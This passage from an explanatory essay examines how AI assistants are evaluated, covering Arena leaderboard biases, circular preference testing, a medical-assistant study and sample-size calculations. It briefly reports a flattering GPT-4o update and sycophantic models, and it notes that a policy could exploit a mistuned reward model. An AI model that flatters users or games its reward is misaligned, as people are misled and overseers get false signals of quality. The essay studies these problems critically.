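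Tone matters too. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, had a language model label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When the analysis allowed for tone and emojis as well as layout, the experimental Llama 4 model dropped in the ranking. (Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them.)

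All of this evidence is observational, as both teams acknowledge. A long answer may win because it explains more, in which case correcting for length underrates the model. A cheerful answer may be cheerful because the news is good. Separating the effects of style from those of content would require showing voters the same content at different lengths and in different tones.

### What Arena has changed

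Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records many fixes to its rankings. In July 2025 the site began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often. That September it began removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. It also started marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes had come in after the model's release. In May 2026 it corrected for two biases in votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests. People favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

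Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions of a model privately, and Arena still shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, and a company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every private score and a strict limit on the number of versions tested privately, such as three at a time.

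The bigger change came in June 2026, when a separate ranking, Agent Arena, began scoring models on longer tasks by what users do instead of how they vote. It looks at actions such as downloading a file, trying again or marking the task a failure. This is much closer to organic feedback, but the scoring has also needed fixing. Its measure of how well a model follows corrections at first counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and getting things right the first time earned nothing. Arena changed the formula in September 2026 to cover every reply it could judge.

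### Testing a model on what it practised

A test can mislead when it uses the same kind of feedback as the training, such as human votes for a model trained on human preferences, or an AI judge for a model trained on a similar judge's scores. OpenAI made the first mistake when it tested the flattering GPT-4o update on users' preferences. The second occurred when an assistant gained 20 points in a role-playing simulator whose judges resembled those it had trained with, but real people didn't notice the improvement.

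Arena's operators don't regard the first case as a mistake. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair answer from a site that sets out to measure preferences, but it doesn't show whether learning from preferences also made the model more accurate or more useful.

The circularity can also make a result more convincing. Lee and colleagues had people compare the policy trained on human labels with the one trained on AI labels, which should have favoured the first, so a tie is stronger evidence for AI feedback than it looks. However, an AI judge had helped choose which version of each policy the human evaluators saw, so an AI's preferences influenced both sides of the comparison.

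A partial remedy is to use judges that had no part in the training, as Suh and colleagues did on WildBench. This guards against one judge's quirks, but not against a bias that all the judges share, such as favoring thorough answers. Researchers could instead test both policies twice, once with human voters and once with AI judges not used in training. If human voters rated the policy trained on human feedback higher and the AI judges rated the autonomously trained one higher, the results would show that people and AI judges favor different answers. Researchers would then need a measure other than preference to decide which policy served users better.

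### When people have to use the answer

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested people's medical decisions rather than their taste. The study gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who has a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

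When given the full scenario directly, the three models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

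The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and they often missed it because the person had left out a symptom. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. People also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

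The usual tests would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. They also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than the real participants did. Across scenarios, the simulated results for conditions were unrelated to the human results, and those for the course of action were only weakly related. The simulated patients were also too consistent, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

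The simulated patients were ordinary chat models told to play the role, so a simulator trained on real users' messages might do better. The three assistants date from 2024, the participants were not ill, and newer models may be better at drawing out symptoms. The study also can't isolate the effect of the source of feedback, because the three models come from different companies and differ in almost every way. It does show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still be of little use to a person. If two kinds of training differed mainly in whether they taught the assistant to ask about the headache, an exam would not detect the difference.

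### How many comparisons it takes

Several of the most important results in this field are ties, so it matters how large a difference the tests could have detected. Suppose people prefer assistant A to assistant B with a true probability *p*. To have an 80% chance of telling this from an even split, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a study needs about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

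independent comparisons. For a preference of 52%, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.02. The ratio is 70, and its square is 4,900.

| True preference for A | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. A result of "no significant difference" from a few hundred comparisons is therefore very weak evidence that no small difference exists.

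Lee and colleagues collected ratings on about 2,000 sets of replies, spread over several tasks and pairs of policies. If a third of these, 667, compared the two policies on helpful dialogue, the margin of error would be 3.8 points, and the reported 52% for AI feedback would fit a true figure from 48% to 56%. A test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if the preference reaches about 55%. On Arena, a preference that large was enough to put nine models between two candidates. Three raters judged each set, which narrows the margin somewhat, but less than collecting three times as many sets would.

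The same caution applies to Suh and colleagues' user study, in which at least 90 participants made at least 450 decisions for each pair of assistants. Users preferred the assistant trained against a simple role-player 50.6% of the time, with a range of 46.5% to 54.9%. That rules out a large benefit but not one of three or four points, because the study could reliably detect only preferences of about 56% or more. The 58.1% preference for the assistant trained against a realistic simulator is much stronger evidence of a benefit, since its range starts at 54.3%.

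Indirect comparisons, which test each model against a shared baseline, are even weaker evidence. In Xu and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries, the model trained on AI labels scored 59.2% against the baseline and the model trained on human labels scored 60.2%. Establishing a one-point gap would take about 38,000 comparisons per model if each model answered separate prompts.

To show that two assistants are equally good, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. If they choose a margin of two percentage points either side of a 50% win rate, and the assistants really are equal, they need about 5,350 comparisons for an 80% chance of success. A two-point difference may well not matter, since a developer could sensibly accept a 48% win rate in exchange for labels at a tenth of the price. But the developer has to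 judge whether that is good value for money, because a significance test doesn't measure it.

### Waiting for the effects

User votes and results on single tasks come too early to show some effects, such as how much a pupil learns. An assistant that writes a pupil's essay will probably please the pupil more than one that asks what the essay is meant to argue, and it will get the homework done sooner. The difference in learning should appear in an exam that the pupil sits without help. To measure it, researchers would randomly assign pupils to one assistant or the other for a term and compare their exam marks.

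Measuring results takes more people than collecting votes, because each person supplies only one result but can vote many times. If marks have a standard deviation of 10, detecting an average gain of one mark takes about 1,570 pupils in each group, or about 1,960 at the start if a fifth of them drop out. Pupils in both groups will also use other assistants at home, which makes any difference between the groups smaller.

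Two experiments described earlier partly measured how well models served users. CollabLLM's users finished their documents faster, which measures their work rather than their preferences, but only over one sitting. The experiment with sycophantic models recorded whether people intended to repair a conflict, and a follow-up a month later could have recorded whether they did.

### A fair test

A fair comparison would require training several copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same algorithm and the same amount of computing, so that only the source of the feedback differed. People and AI judges would have to work from the same instructions, which they didn't in Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiment. Training settings would need to be tuned separately for each reward, since a KL penalty that suits one reward model may let a policy exploit another. Each kind of training would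 also have to be run several times, because two runs with the same feedback can turn out differently.

"The same budget" can mean the same number of labels or the same amount of money. At Lee and colleagues' prices, $50,000 buys about 75,000 human labels or 833,000 AI labels. Comparing equal numbers of labels shows whose judgment is better per label, while comparing equal spending shows which kind a developer should buy. A good study would do both, because the winner could easily be different.

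The researchers would then test the assistants with people who had supplied none of the labels, brought their own requests and didn't know which assistant they were using. Some would compare replies side by side. Others would use a single assistant for several weeks, since someone who always sees two replies gets help from both. The researchers would record votes, whether the task succeeded, how long it took, how many errors an expert found, and what the user thought of the result later.

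Lee and colleagues come closest to the training comparison needed, because they varied little except the source of the labels. For summaries, however, they started the two reward models from different versions of the underlying model because each performed better that way. Their tasks were short, their evaluators didn't need the answers, and they didn't measure outcomes. Suh and colleagues held even more constant and tested their assistants in live conversations, but they didn't train any assistant on human judgments. Bean and colleagues measured success against doctors' answers and included a control group, but they used models that hadn't been trained for the comparison.

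One study could combine all three approaches by putting policies like Lee and colleagues' into live conversations like Suh and colleagues' and scoring what people achieve, as Bean and colleagues did. If each participant made five comparisons, and these were similar enough that it took 8,800 to give as much information as 4,900 independent ones, the study would need about 1,760 people. Even at ten times the £2.25 that Bean and colleagues paid each participant, this would cost about £40,000, less than the 92,000 human labels for Lee and colleagues' summaries would have cost.
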